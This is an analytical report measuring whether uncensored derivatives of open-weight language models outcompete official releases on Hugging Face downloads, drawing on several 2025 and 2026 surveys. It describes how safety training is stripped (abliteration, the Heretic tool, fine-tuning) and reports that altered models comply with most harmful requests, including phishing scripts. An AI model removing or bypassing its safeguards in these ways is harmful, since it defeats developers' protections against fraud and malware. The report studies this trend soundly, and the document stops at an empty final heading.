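# Do uncensored versions of open-weight AI models get more use than the official releases?

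## What is being compared, and what a download count measures

An open-weight model is a language model whose weights (the trained numbers that determine how it responds to text) anyone can download, run and alter. The best-known families include Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek. An open-weight model is not necessarily open source. Running or altering a model requires only its weights, but the Open Source Initiative's widely used definition of open source also asks for detailed information about the training data. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 39% of downloads in 2025 went to models that disclosed their training data.

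Developers usually train open-weight models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with fraud. But Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) of the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels point out that a developer cannot recall a model after release, and that other people can get past its safeguards by training it further. Many people have done this and published the altered copies, often with "uncensored" in the name. It is hard to establish whether these copies get more use than the originals, because using a model on one's own computer leaves no public trace. The main public evidence is the download count on the Hub, the website of the company Hugging Face, which hosts over two million models and is the usual place to get open-weight ones.

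### Official releases and what people make from them

A developer first trains a base model to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. Because a base model continues text, it may follow a user's question with more questions instead of an answer. The developer then trains it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. The result is the instruct release, which often has "Instruct" or "it" in its name, as in Alibaba's Qwen2-72B-Instruct.

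Most of the refusals come from this later training. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) describes two common methods. Reinforcement learning with human feedback uses people's judgements of answers to train a separate scoring model, which then guides the language model's training. Direct preference optimization adjusts the language model's parameters directly from such judgements, without a scoring model. The fair comparison for an uncensored copy is therefore the official instruct release, because a base model has had little refusal training to undo.

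Versions of a model made by other people are called derivatives. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* lists four kinds. A fine-tune is the product of more training on new examples. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a user loads on top of the original. A merge combines the weights of two or more models. A quantized copy stores the original weights at lower numerical precision, which makes the file smaller and lets it run on cheaper hardware. The list has no entry for direct edits of the weights. Abliteration, the best-known edit of this kind, suppresses a model's tendency to refuse requests and does not involve ordinary retraining. Uploaders have to file an abliterated model under one of the four listed kinds.

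An uncensored derivative is any version that someone has altered, by any technique, so that it refuses less. Many fine-tunes and merges have other purposes, such as better coding or better Japanese, and many derivatives are not meant to change the model's behavior at all. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, drew family trees for the 1.86 million models then on the Hub. The tree for IBM's Granite 3.1 held 146 derivatives and was five generations deep. Of Granite's eighteen direct children, five were fine-tunes and thirteen were quantized copies.

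Those thirteen are repackaged copies of the same model in another file format or at another level of compression. GGUF is the most important format for home use. According to Hugging Face's *GGUF*, it puts a whole model into a single file and supports many levels of compression. Heavy compression can make a model somewhat less accurate, but people don't make GGUF copies to change what the model will refuse.

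Uncensoring also differs from jailbreaking, in which a user prompts an unaltered model into giving an answer it would normally refuse. Sokhansanj distinguishes the two by whether the model's weights have been permanently changed. Someone who downloads the official release and jailbreaks it still counts as a user of the official release, so figures on uncensored derivatives can miss much of the demand for unrestricted answers.

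### Three meanings of "outcompete"

People who claim that uncensored models are beating the official ones may mean any of three things, and some of these can be true while others are false.

One version of the claim is that all uncensored derivatives together get more use than all official releases together. This is the boldest version and the hardest to check, because it requires counting all use on both sides.

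A matched comparison sets an official release against uncensored derivatives of the same model, in the same format, on the same date. Matching removes much of the noise. If the uncensored versions come out ahead, that is fairly good evidence about that one model but little evidence about the total across all models, since someone may have picked that model because the result was striking.

The remaining claim is about one group of users, typically people who run models at home. Uncensored copies could be the most popular choice among hobbyists and still account for a small share of all use, if companies run official releases in large volumes. Evidence for this kind of claim has to show who the users are, and a public download count doesn't.

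### The share formula

Let U be the use of uncensored derivatives and O the use of official releases. The aggregate share is

U / (U + O)

and it passes one half when the uncensored side is ahead. "Use" can be downloads, or it can be tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) where a company runs the model on its servers for customers. A derivative that someone made for another purpose, such as the Japanese fine-tune, belongs in neither U nor O. Putting such models into the denominator as well would make the uncensored share smaller.

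The harder decision is how to count GGUF copies of the official release made by third parties. For example, a developer's own repository (the set of files behind one model page) might have 100,000 downloads, while three volunteers' unaltered GGUF copies have 100,000 each and a fourth volunteer's uncensored GGUF version has 120,000. If only the developer's page counts as official, the uncensored version has 120,000 of 220,000 downloads, or 55%. If the three unaltered copies also count as official, its share is 120,000 of 520,000, or 23%. The uncensored repository still ranks first among the five, because the official model's downloads are spread over four pages.

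The lower figure is the right one. A person who downloads an unaltered GGUF copy has chosen a file format and still gets the developer's model, including its refusals. For the same reason, a GGUF copy of an uncensored model belongs in U. People also have ordinary reasons to avoid the developer's page. Hugging Face advises uploaders to consider a separate repository for quantized versions, so even a developer's own GGUF files may be missing from the main count. Some developers require users to log in and accept terms before downloading, and Sokhansanj notes that third parties who host the same model often do not.

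An analyst who left the repackagers out of O would omit the most popular source in Longpre and colleagues' data. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, lmstudio-community, a group that converts other people's models for home use, took 16.4% of the downloads, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek's own pages and 4.6% for Qwen's. Together with two similar groups, lmstudio-community had over 22%. The figures also cover image and video models, and one of the three groups, comfy, works mostly on those.

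*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks which open models developers build on. It leaves GGUF re-uploads out of its derivative counts so that a change of format does not look like new work. That makes sense for counting how many new models descend from Qwen, but a share of use would have to include the re-uploads, because people use those copies too.

### How Hugging Face counts

According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the server adds one to a model's download count each time it receives a request for a "query file", by default a small configuration file such as config.json. A model repository may contain dozens of files, so counting every file would record a single visit as dozens of downloads. For some software libraries, a different file is counted.

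Both GET and HEAD requests count as downloads. A GET request fetches a file, while a HEAD request retrieves only information about it, such as whether it has changed. A program that checks on each start whether its saved copy is current can therefore raise the count without fetching the model again. In an old forum thread, *How are downloads calculated for a model in the hub?*, the user jodiak reported 11 downloads of a private model despite never having used it. The reply was that the counter rose even when Hugging Face's own hosted service loaded a model, and that the company would look into excluding such loads.

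For GGUF repositories, Hugging Face instead counts requests for every GGUF file, because these files need no separate configuration file. A repository often offers one model at many levels of compression, and someone who clones all of it adds one download for each GGUF file. Hugging Face acknowledges this overcount but says that most people and programs download a single file.

Download counts do not show how many people downloaded a model. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* states that download figures are "not deduplicated by user". Its *Datasets Download Stats* explains that all the dataset files one internet address downloads within five minutes count as a single download, but the company's account of model downloads mentions no such step. Hugging Face sells logs that would allow a count of distinct downloaders, but only as an add-on to its Enterprise Plus plan and only for the customer's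 own models.

Longpre and colleagues, several of whom work at Hugging Face, had access to internal data and counted at most one download per user per day. Nearly everyone else has to work with raw counts.

Hugging Face publishes two raw download counts for each model, "downloads" for the last 30 days and "downloads_all_time" for the total since the repository was created. The choice of count can decide which model comes out ahead. The all-time count favours the official release, because an uncensored derivative always comes out later. The 30-day count favours models released that month. It can also fall from one day to the next as busy days drop out of the window. The forum thread *Model download statistics* began with a researcher's confusion about such a drop.

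The all-time download figure should only rise, but in June 2026 it fell for several public models. A developer posted daily readings in *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026). Between June 8 and June 13, the total for Qwen3.5-4B fell 8.6%, from 19.7 million to 18.0 million, and the total for DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell 10.4%. Hugging Face replied that this was a known issue the team was working on, but did not give a cause. Comparing all-time figures from different weeks is therefore unreliable, even for the same model.

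### Downloads, people and the direction of the errors

A download count can differ greatly from the number of users. For example, one person might rent 20 cloud machines to experiment with an uncensored model. Each machine starts empty and has to download the model, which adds 20 downloads. Meanwhile, a company could download the official release once, store it, and serve a million customers from that copy. The uncensored model would then have 20 of the 21 downloads, or 95%, but only one of the 1,000,001 users. Longpre and colleagues' daily limit would reduce the 20 downloads to one if Hugging Face could tell that the machines had the same user, which is difficult when each has its own internet address.

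Real counts mix many such cases, and some of the resulting errors have a likely direction.

Automated requests probably make the uncensored share look too small. Developers of AI software run tests around the clock, and these tests download models. Longpre and colleagues give the example of vLLM, a program for running models on servers. Its tests repeatedly downloaded OPT-125M, a small Meta model that hardly anyone used for anything else. Lambert and Brand find that download counts are most inflated for small models. Test scripts presumably download official releases far more often than uncensored versions, so most of these automated downloads should be counted in O.

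The GGUF rule has the opposite effect if uncensored derivatives appear in GGUF more often than official models do, because a hobbyist who tries three compression levels of one model is counted three times. Comparing GGUF with GGUF removes much of this error, but not all, since one repository may offer four files and another twenty.

Sokhansanj found that some repositories, including uncensored ones, had hidden or untracked downloads. According to a forum answer in *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing zero?*, a repository can also show zero downloads, however many people fetch the weights, if it contains no file that the server recognises as a query file. Deleted models are missing even from Longpre and colleagues' internal data, which covered only models that were still public when they collected it. Large companies seldom delete a popular release, so the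 missing models are more likely to be in U.

A search for "uncensored" will miss altered models whose makers chose a different word, and will include models that have the word in the title but still refuse much as before. The Hub's own labels are not much more reliable, because Hugging Face infers them or takes them from the uploader. Snider and Virgil, who publish altered versions of Gemma 4, had one listed as "quantized" until they corrected it to "finetune". Sorting by label before then would have put a model with changed weights among the unaltered copies.

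The largest error probably comes from hosted inference, where a provider runs the model and customers send it requests. Lambert and Brand note that a large deployment can count as a single download and that cloud services keep their own stored copies. If providers offer mainly official releases, the download share overstates the uncensored share of actual use, perhaps by a lot. Lambert and Brand respond to general doubts about download counts by saying that all the usage data they could find correlates strongly with downloads. But their data covers about 1,500 mainstream models from established developers. The correlation could hold among those models and still fail between official and uncensored ones, if people run the two in different places.

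Hugging Face tells researchers that its download counts are less reliable for fine-grained rankings or absolute comparisons. In *Why do we call "download counts" a noisy variable?*, yjernite adds that Hugging Face counts repositories with several quantization types differently. Totals can also shrink by a tenth in five days, so an uncensored copy with 1.1 times the downloads of its official counterpart is effectively tied with it. Counting rules alone are much less likely to produce a tenfold lead, although one script that repeatedly downloads a small model might.

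## The 2025 survey of 8,608 uncensored repositories

*Uncensored AI in the Wild*, published in the journal Future Internet in October 2025, is the main attempt to add up the downloads of uncensored derivatives across the whole Hub. Its author, Bahrad Sokhansanj of Drexel University, found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts. These repositories had 43.1 million downloads in total by September 9, 2025, slightly more than one official Qwen model had at the time. That is probably 2% to 3% of the downloads of comparable language models, though other reasonable choices about what to count put the share anywhere from about 1% to 6%.

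### How the survey found its models

Sokhansanj wrote a program that searched the Hub for 18 terms in repository names, tags and model cards (the descriptions uploaders write). Some terms, such as "uncensored" and the stem "abliterat", are fairly specific, but others, such as "unlock", "freed", "unsafe" and "roleplay", are ordinary words with many uses.

The program then removed duplicates, retrieved each repository's details and filtered out anything that was not a generative language model, such as image generators and speech recognizers. It kept any repository labeled "text-generation" and any that no exclusion rule caught. None of the rules tested whether someone had altered the model to refuse less.

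Download figures were unavailable for 837 of the 8,608 repositories, or 9.7%. The other 7,771 had 43,066,092 downloads, an average of about 5,500 each. If the 837 had the same average, the total would be about 47.7 million.

### Whether the models refuse less

Sokhansanj tested how uncensored these models were by giving 20 of them, along with five unaltered models, 50 requests that a safety-trained model might refuse. The model DeepSeek R1 drafted the requests and he edited them. He avoided the standard public test sets because people who uncensor models may have used them in training. OpenAI's GPT-5 graded the answers, and both partial and full answers counted as compliance. He also graded 300 of the answers by hand, and GPT-5's judgments of whether the model had complied matched his 99.7% of the time.

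The altered models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, and the unaltered ones with 19.2%. A September 2025 preprint of *Uncensored AI in the Wild* reported 74.1% and 18.8% with a less accurate grader, so the gap does not depend much on the grader. One unaltered model, a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, raised its group's average by complying with 39% of the requests. The other four averaged about 14%.

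Almost half of the requests concerned Chinese regulations, and one asked for a poem in praise of Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty. Many people outside China would consider such a poem harmless, so the 19.2% does not measure how often the models gave dangerous answers. For a narrower group of plainly harmful instructions, such as writing a phishing script, compliance rose from about zero in the unaltered models to more than 75% in the altered ones.

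The altered models also varied widely in compliance. In the preprint's scores, the most compliant model answered 96% of the requests, while the least compliant answered 35% and refused more often than the unmodified DeepSeek model. People who download a model because it is labeled uncensored may therefore get more refusals than they expected.

The 20 models were not a random sample, because the selection program favoured large and recent models and took at most one from each family it recognised. All 20 have at least about 14 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), while the most common size in the survey is about 8 billion. More importantly, 18 of the 20 have "abliterated" or "uncensored" in their names. The test is good evidence that models with those labels usually refuse much less than official releases, but it provides little evidence about the repositories that entered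 the survey through the terms "roleplay" or "unlock".

### What the keywords catch and miss

A model trained to write better fictional dialogue may well have "roleplay" in its name, even if the training didn't change what it refuses. Because the search also covered model cards, a routine warning about unsafe answers could be enough to include an ordinary model. The term "jailbreak" could even match a model trained to resist jailbreaks.

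At least one large account seems to have been included by accident. The preprint of *Uncensored AI in the Wild* lists FreedomIntelligence in a chart of the accounts with the most downloads. That name contains the search term "freed", so any language model from the account would match, whatever the model did. The article doesn't give totals for each keyword, so a reader can't subtract the doubtful ones. But Sokhansanj stored the results for each term and published his data, so another researcher could subtract them.

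The search also missed models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, used links between models instead of a word search. Its program, UFinder, started from 1,218 models already known to be uncensored, plus 89 uncensored and 82 censored training datasets. It built a network of 17,104 language models, linked by copying, compression, merging and shared training data. A neural network then spread the labels "censored" and "uncensored" along those links, identifying 11,598 uncensored models. The researchers checked a random sample of 84, and all were uncensored.

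That is 35% more models than the keyword survey found at about the same time. The difference in downloads is probably smaller, because uploaders who want an uncensored model to be popular have good reason to put "uncensored" in its name, where people search for it. If downloads rose in proportion to the number of models, the total would be about 58 million.

### A few accounts and many compressed copies

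Downloads in the survey are heavily concentrated. Sokhansanj reports that the top five accounts had 60.6% of them, the top ten 76.8% and the top twenty 85.8%. (The article's abstract credits "the top 5%" of providers with over 60%, which must be a slip. Five percent of 1,303 accounts is 65 accounts, and the top twenty alone had far more than 60%.)

The largest account, mradermacher, had 1,593 repositories and 9.2 million downloads, or 21.5% of all downloads in the survey. Its repositories averaged about 5,800 downloads each, close to the survey average, so it leads mainly because it publishes so many. Loïck Bourdois's *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* (2025) describes mradermacher as a group of people whose downloads come mainly from compressed copies of models. TheBloke, another of the top accounts, is also known for compressed copies and has published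 nothing new since 2024.

The concentration therefore partly reflects who repackages models. Someone else may have uncensored them, and other accounts could convert the same models if mradermacher disappeared.

The importance of these accounts also casts doubt on one of the survey's findings. Sokhansanj reports that compressed models made up 47.5% of the repositories but only 10.1% of the downloads, and concludes that people prefer uncensored models at full or nearly full precision. He also reports 2.76 million downloads for all GGUF models, but mradermacher alone had 9.2 million.

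A chart in the preprint of *Uncensored AI in the Wild* resolves most of the contradiction. It breaks down 29.6 million downloads once by file format and again by the number of bits used to store each weight. The format breakdown shows 24.5 million downloads for GGUF, so the 2.76 million in the text looks like a mistake. The bit breakdown shows only 3.0 million downloads (10.1%) at 8 bits or fewer. Another 26.2 million are labeled "32-bit", which is supposed to mean uncompressed.

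However, the "32-bit" group also included every repository not labeled with a number of bits. A GGUF repository often offers many levels of compression, so its name may not mention any of them. At least 21 million of the 24.5 million GGUF downloads must be in this group, because the other groups in that half of the chart are too small to hold them. The 10.1% therefore measures how often uploaders label the number of bits and does not support the conclusion about full precision.

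On the corrected figures, GGUF accounts for at least 57% of the survey's 43.1 million downloads. This suggests that people mostly download uncensored models to run them on their own computers. The total also includes some double counting, because Hugging Face counts each GGUF file separately.

### The comparison with one official model

Sokhansanj notes that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is commonly run locally, had 38.4 million downloads when he collected his data. All the uncensored repositories together had 12% more.

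This comparison would be meaningless if one figure covered 30 days and the other covered all time. The article doesn't specify which count it used, but both figures appear to be all-time totals. It describes mradermacher's downloads as running "through the cutoff date", which suggests a running total. The evidence is stronger for the Qwen model, which Lambert and Brand list at 133.8 million downloads on May 23, 2026. If it already had at least 38.4 million in September 2025, it gained at most about 95 million in the next eight and a half months, or about 11 million a month. A monthly figure of 38.4 million would have been more than three times that rate.

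The comparison favours the uncensored models in two ways. First, their total covers a longer period. Both totals end on the same date, but the survey's chart of uncensored models begins in January 2023, while the official Qwen2.5 model came out in September 2024 and collected its downloads in about a year. Second, the uncensored total includes third parties' GGUF copies, while the Qwen total covers only the developer's own repository.

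Bourdois found that the most downloaded language model on October 1, 2025 was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a smaller official release from the same series as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

### The aggregate share

The obvious next step is to divide the survey's total by all downloads from the Hub. Longpre and colleagues counted about 2.2 billion from June 2020 to August 2025, which gives a share of 2.0%. (They also mention a cumulative total of 1.7 billion without explaining the difference. That would give 2.5%.)

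This division mixes two kinds of count. The 43.1 million is a raw figure, while the total from Longpre and colleagues is deduplicated by user and leaves out models with fewer than 200 downloads. That total also covers every type of model, including ones that generate images or classify text.

Raw download counts are much higher than deduplicated ones. Bourdois found 45.4 billion raw downloads across the Hub on October 1, 2025, more than twenty times the deduplicated total. The data published with *Charting and Navigating Hugging Face's Model Atlas* (2025) includes a model with 2.17 billion raw downloads by March 2025, nearly as many as Longpre and colleagues count for all models combined. Some repeated downloads may be deliberate. In December 2025 the website AI World noted that people can download a model many times to raise its count.

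The uncensored models account for 0.09% of raw downloads from the Hub, but this is a poor measure of their popularity because most downloads are of small models not designed for chat. In Bourdois's data, the 50 most downloaded organisations and individuals account for 80% of all downloads. Among their models whose size he could determine, those with fewer than a billion parameters received 92.5% of downloads. Many of these small models turn text into numbers for a search engine or sort it into categories.

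Bourdois also reports that decoder models, the type behind chatbots, had 9.5% of the top 50's downloads, or about 3.46 billion. The uncensored total equals 1.2% of that. The decoder total is the best match for the survey's raw count, but it is rough. Leaving out language models from everyone outside the top 50 makes the uncensored share look too large, while including old and very small text generators makes it look too small.

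Lambert and Brand offer a narrower denominator. The prominent language models they track had 339 million downloads at the start of March 2025 and 2.04 billion a year later. They give no total for September 2025, halfway between those dates, but steady percentage growth would put it at about 830 million. The total was at least 649 million, because Qwen had 325.4 million downloads that month and Llama had 323.7 million.

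Taking these figures as O in the share formula gives:

43.1 / (43.1 + 830) = 4.9%

43.1 / (43.1 + 649) = 6.2%

Both results are probably too high, mainly because O omits other people's unaltered copies of official models. Bourdois finds that individuals who publish compressed copies received 15.6% of the top 50's downloads of models with at least a billion parameters, or about 415 million downloads. That is nearly ten times the entire uncensored total, although some of those copies are themselves uncensored.

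Lambert and Brand also removed unusual spikes from their data up to July 2025. Elsewhere they report over 3 billion downloads for the same models by March 2026, compared with 2.04 billion in their main series. The filter probably explains much of the difference. Raising the 830 million by the same proportion and adding the 415 million lowers the uncensored share to about 2.6%.

Their list also includes base models, which strictly belong in neither U nor O. Removing them would not change the comparison much, since they account for about 11% of downloads among the ten most downloaded models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

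| Downloads compared with the uncensored total | Size | Uncensored share | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models, deduplicated (Longpre and colleagues) | 2.2 billion | 2.0% | Mixes raw and deduplicated counts |
| All models, raw (Bourdois) | 45.4 billion | 0.09% | Mostly small models for other tasks |
| Decoder language models, top 50 (Bourdois) | 3.46 billion | 1.2% | Includes old and very small models |
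| Prominent language models, estimated for September 2025 (Lambert and Brand) | 830 million | 4.9% | Omits other people's unaltered copies |
| Qwen and Llama only (Lambert and Brand) | 649 million | 6.2% | Omits all other developers |
| Prominent language models, adjusted for the filter and unaltered copies | 1.64 billion | 2.6% | Combines two sources and a rough correction |

The adjusted figure is the most reasonable single estimate, but it depends on enough guesswork that the range of 1% to 6% is more reliable. Errors in the survey could move the figure further. If 58 million uncensored downloads were compared with only Qwen and Llama, the share would be 8.2%. Removing the role-play models and other false matches would lower it by an unknown amount.

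The uncensored share could be larger among people who run models at home. As a rough check, the survey's 24.5 million GGUF downloads equal about 6% of the 415 million downloads of compressed copies from individuals in Bourdois's top 50. The actual share is probably lower, because the 415 million excludes downloads from companies such as LM Studio and Unsloth, which also publish many compressed copies.

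None of these corrections brings the uncensored models close to half of all downloads. They would have needed 19 times as many downloads as the survey found to match even the estimate of 830 million for official models. Missing names and missing counts might add a third or a half to the survey's total. Downloads also leave out hosted inference, where Sokhansanj found almost no uncensored models offered.

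The survey is more than a year old, and people have published many more uncensored models since. But according to Lambert and Brand's figures, downloads of official models rose about two and a half times in the six months after the survey, if the estimate of 830 million is right. Uncensored downloads would have had to pass 100 million by March 2026 to keep the same share.

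## The 2026 survey of who makes, copies and builds on uncensored models

People began publishing uncensored models much faster soon after the 2025 survey. The fullest account of that growth is *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, which the AI security company 10a Labs released in September 2026. It covers January 2024 to early March 2026. In that period, 10a Labs found 3,471 altered models and 8,164 repackaged copies on Hugging Face. The number of new altered models per month nearly quadrupled toward the end of the period. The company also examined 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use such models. The study doesn't include download totals or a comparable count of applications built on official models, so it is much better evidence about supply than about use.

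### How 10a Labs sorted the repositories

10a Labs searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and collected everything published by 15 prolific accounts. This produced 17,727 candidate repositories. OpenAI's GPT-5 rejected 5,367 (30.3%) as false matches and sorted the rest into 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 repackaged copies, 547 merges and 178 training datasets.

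Unlike the keyword matching in the 2025 survey, this step could reject ordinary models that happened to contain a search term. But the company ran GPT-5 only once, had no person check its decisions and did not measure how often it was wrong. The study also includes no tests of whether the models refuse less.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow*, the 2025 study that identified uncensored models by their links to other models, gives some idea of how large the errors could be. It compared several methods on 2,436 models, half of them uncensored. Keyword matching classified 74% correctly, and Meta's Llama 3.3, which read each model's description and other details, 85%. GPT-5 is a stronger model and probably did better, although it had to choose among five categories instead of two. If it was also wrong 15% of the time, about 2,700 of the 17,727 repositories are in the wrong category.

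### Many makers and a few large copiers

At least 1,055 accounts published original uncensored models, and at least 1,011 published repackaged copies. Only 24% of the accounts that made originals also repackaged models. Most makers (61%) published just one original, and together they account for about 19% of the originals. The 22 most productive accounts made 31%.

10a Labs attributes 52% of the repackaged copies to three accounts. The largest, mradermacher, published 2,905 copies and also had the most downloads in the 2025 survey. Triangle104 published 936 and RichardErkhov published 364. RichardErkhov claims to be part of "Team mradermacher", so two of the three may be one group.

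It is less clear whether these accounts specialize in uncensored models. According to the study, such models make up 80% of mradermacher's output and 6% of RichardErkhov's. But the study also reports that RichardErkhov has more than 26,000 models in total, and 364 uncensored models is only 1.4% of that. Something is wrong with the 6%, which makes the 80% doubtful too.

There are 2.4 copies for every original on average, but some makers' models are copied far more often. Other accounts made about 1,800 copies of huihui-ai's 192 models, or more than nine per model. Other makers' originals average just under two copies each. Some of this copying responds to demand, because mradermacher takes public requests and has had roughly 3,000 discussions with users about them. But a request shows only that at least one person wanted the model.

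The copies also inflate repository counts. They make up 67% of the models in the 10a Labs data, excluding datasets, and 74.5% in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*. At those rates, a count of 12,000 uncensored models on the Hub would include about 3,000 to 4,000 distinct ones, most of them in several file formats.

### The surge in uploads

From January 2024 to October 2025, people published about 89 original uncensored models a month. Over the next four and a half months, the average was about 338. The main cause was Heretic, a program released in late 2025 that automatically removes refusals from models. 10a Labs found no models made with Heretic in October 2025 and 132 in November, or 55.5% of that month's originals. Heretic's share in early 2026 was 54%.

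Heretic probably doesn't explain all of the increase. If it produced about 55% of the 338 models a month, other methods produced about 150, still well above the earlier average of 89. That average covers 22 months, so it doesn't show any growth within them. *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, which includes copies in its counts, reports that new uncensored models rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025, before anyone had used Heretic.

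Automation brought in new makers and made them more productive. The number of makers rose from about 640 to 1,055 after Heretic appeared. Heretic's users published an average of 4.6 models each, and about half published more than one, compared with 25% to 31% of people who used fine-tuning. One account used Heretic on models from 72 families in 79 days, so it is unlikely that many people were waiting for each model.

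Makers of uncensored models mostly work on official models that are already popular. In the first quarter of 2024, Chinese models were the starting point for 1% of new uncensored repositories. By the second quarter of 2025 the share was 55%, and it has since varied between 43% and 51%. Alibaba's Qwen accounts for 80% of the Chinese total. 10a Labs attributes the change to Qwen's wide use, not to a preference for Chinese models among the makers. Because successful official releases tend to attract many uncensored copies, the number of copies can grow while use of the original grows even faster.

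### Applications on GitHub

Applications are better evidence of use than uploads, because a developer who builds an application on an uncensored model has at least chosen it for a purpose. 10a Labs narrowed 44,705 GitHub repositories to 1,643 applications that "integrate, recommend, or default to" an uncensored model. This definition is broad, since an application can qualify by recommending an uncensored model even if most of its users run something else.

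Of the 1,643 applications, 37% are general chatbots, 16% are cybersecurity tools and another 16% are document-processing tools. Only 92, or about 6%, are for sexual role-play or storytelling.

The study classifies 411 applications (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning their purpose is hacking, fraud, writing malware or producing content that exploits the lack of safeguards. It classifies the other 75% as ambiguous. It has no category for harmless applications, so a program that summarizes documents counts as ambiguous if it uses an uncensored model.

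*Consiglieres in the Shadow* reports a much lower figure. Its search of GitHub for the names of uncensored models found 229 applications, and it classed 14 (6%) as malicious, all of them for sexual role-play or storytelling. It describes most of the 229 as benign tools that people run on their own computers. Two people reviewed every application, so this figure was checked more carefully, but the sample is smaller and older. 10a Labs also searched for 37 terms describing applications, which may have turned up more projects that advertise hacking.

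Of the 1,643 applications, 499 (30%) are built on models from the Dolphin family. Only 109 are built on models from huihui-ai, even though other accounts copy those models heavily. 10a Labs attributes Dolphin's lead mainly to its presence in the registry of Ollama, a program for running models on a personal computer. Developers can install a model from that registry with one command. Ollama appears in the instructions for 43% of the applications, and direct downloads from Hugging Face appear in those for 14%.

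The timing also suggests that uploads did not drive the growth in applications. Developers created about 30 of these applications a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The growth sped up in mid-2025, several months before Heretic appeared. The company attributes the growth more to uncensored models becoming easier to install than to the number of models available.

The second half of that conclusion is stronger than the first, because the surge in uploads can't have caused an acceleration that came before it. Ollama's convenience doesn't explain why a developer would choose an uncensored model, since it installs official models just as easily. Coding assistants were also making it much easier to publish software of every kind in 2025, and applications built on official models may have grown as fast or faster, but the study has no figures for those. Its application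 figures also stop in late 2025, too early to show any delayed effect of the surge.

Most of the applications seem to have few users. GitHub users star projects they like or want to find again, and the applications together have just over 11,600 stars, or about seven each. The 109 applications that use huihui-ai's models have 4,264 of these stars, and the rest average fewer than five each. The role-play and storytelling applications average 3.7. Plenty of people use software without starring it, but with so few stars, many of these applications are probably personal projects.

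### Supply can grow without use

The number of uncensored models can grow without more people using them. Suppose people download each month's new uncensored models 1,000 times in total. If the number of new models rises by 280%, from 89 to 338 a month, the average number of downloads per model falls from about 11 to about three.

Most uncensored models already had a small audience before the surge. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, only 7.9% of the models had more than 10,000 downloads, and the average model had seven likes, but 25 models had more than a million downloads each. Adding several hundred models a month would mostly increase the number of little-used models, unless one of them became popular.

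The same researchers also examined commercial websites, where one downloaded model can serve many people. They identified the models behind 65 of the 188 sites they started with, all of which offered uncensored text generation. Of those 65 sites, 52 used at least one open model that the researchers classified as uncensored. The other 13 advertised an uncensored service, but the researchers found no such model behind it. Among the 52, 71% also offered censored or closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o.

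One of these sites, a role-play service, had over 14,000 active users, according to figures on its Discord server, and ran two Dolphin models under other names. Such sites are evidence of a market for uncensored models, but its size is unknown because neither study measured how much of the sites' text comes from those models.

### Models found through their relatives

The network in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* classified 98.9% of its test models correctly, but the test was fairly easy. Half were models that a directory or their own makers had labeled uncensored, and the censored half came from established organizations that described their safety training. A hobbyist's role-play model with a vague description is harder to classify. For a later check of 84 models, the researchers drew 12 from the list for each of four methods of making them, then added the models these were built from. This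 underrepresented compressed copies, which made up a quarter of the models drawn but are three quarters of the list.

Makers use descriptions or tags to advertise uncensored content in general for about 44% of the listed models, sexual role-play for 30%, and offensive cybersecurity for only 3.6%. A model can appear in more than one of these groups.

The survey's list is a poor measure of uncensored derivatives because it includes any model that lacks proper safeguards, whether someone removed them or the developer never added any. The most downloaded entry is Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model from the French company Mistral AI, with 20.0 million downloads. Two of Mistral's official instruct releases come next. Seven of the top ten are unaltered releases from Mistral or the research group EleutherAI. In a comparison of uncensored and official models, the instruct releases among them count as official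 and the base models count as neither.

The average of 15,461 downloads per model implies a total of about 179 million, four times the total in the 2025 survey. The seven unaltered releases account for 73 million of that. The remaining 107 million still includes other models of the same kind, such as Zephyr, a chat model that Hugging Face's own researchers trained from a Mistral base model. Even if all 107 million were downloads of uncensored derivatives, they would make up about 6% of the combined total when added to the adjusted estimate of 1.64 billion official downloads, or 14% when added to official downloads of Qwen and Llama alone.

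The list also includes official Mistral releases, so some people who want fewer refusals can get them without an altered copy.

### Later counts

By July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic", according to the Transformer newsletter article *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). An online catalogue of abliterated models gives an undated count of more than 15,000, from more than 3,600 authors.

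| Source | Date | What the number includes | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | July 2025 | Language models without safeguards, including copies and unaltered base models | 11,598 |
| The 2025 keyword survey | September 2025 | Repositories that match any of 18 terms, including copies | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs, originals | Early March 2026 | Altered models published since January 2024 | 3,471 |
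| 10a Labs, all models | Early March 2026 | The same, plus merges and repackaged copies | 12,182 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models with one of three tags | Over 6,500 |
| Online catalogue | Undated | Abliterated models, including compressed and repackaged versions | Over 15,000 |

These numbers don't show a trend because they use different definitions and cover different periods. The count falls from 12,182 in March 2026 to 6,500 in July because the July figure includes only tagged models, and many uploaders put "uncensored" in a model's name or description without adding a tag. The catalogue covers more than its name suggests, since it also accepts models altered by fine-tuning and lists each compressed version. It updates hourly, while 10a Labs stopped collecting in March, when uploads were near their peak. 10a Labs also left out models published before 2024, including early ones that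 still had many downloads in the 2025 survey.

Even 15,000 would be less than 1% of the more than two million models on the Hub. That is a share of repositories, not of use, and most models on the Hub get hardly any use either.

### What Hugging Face removes

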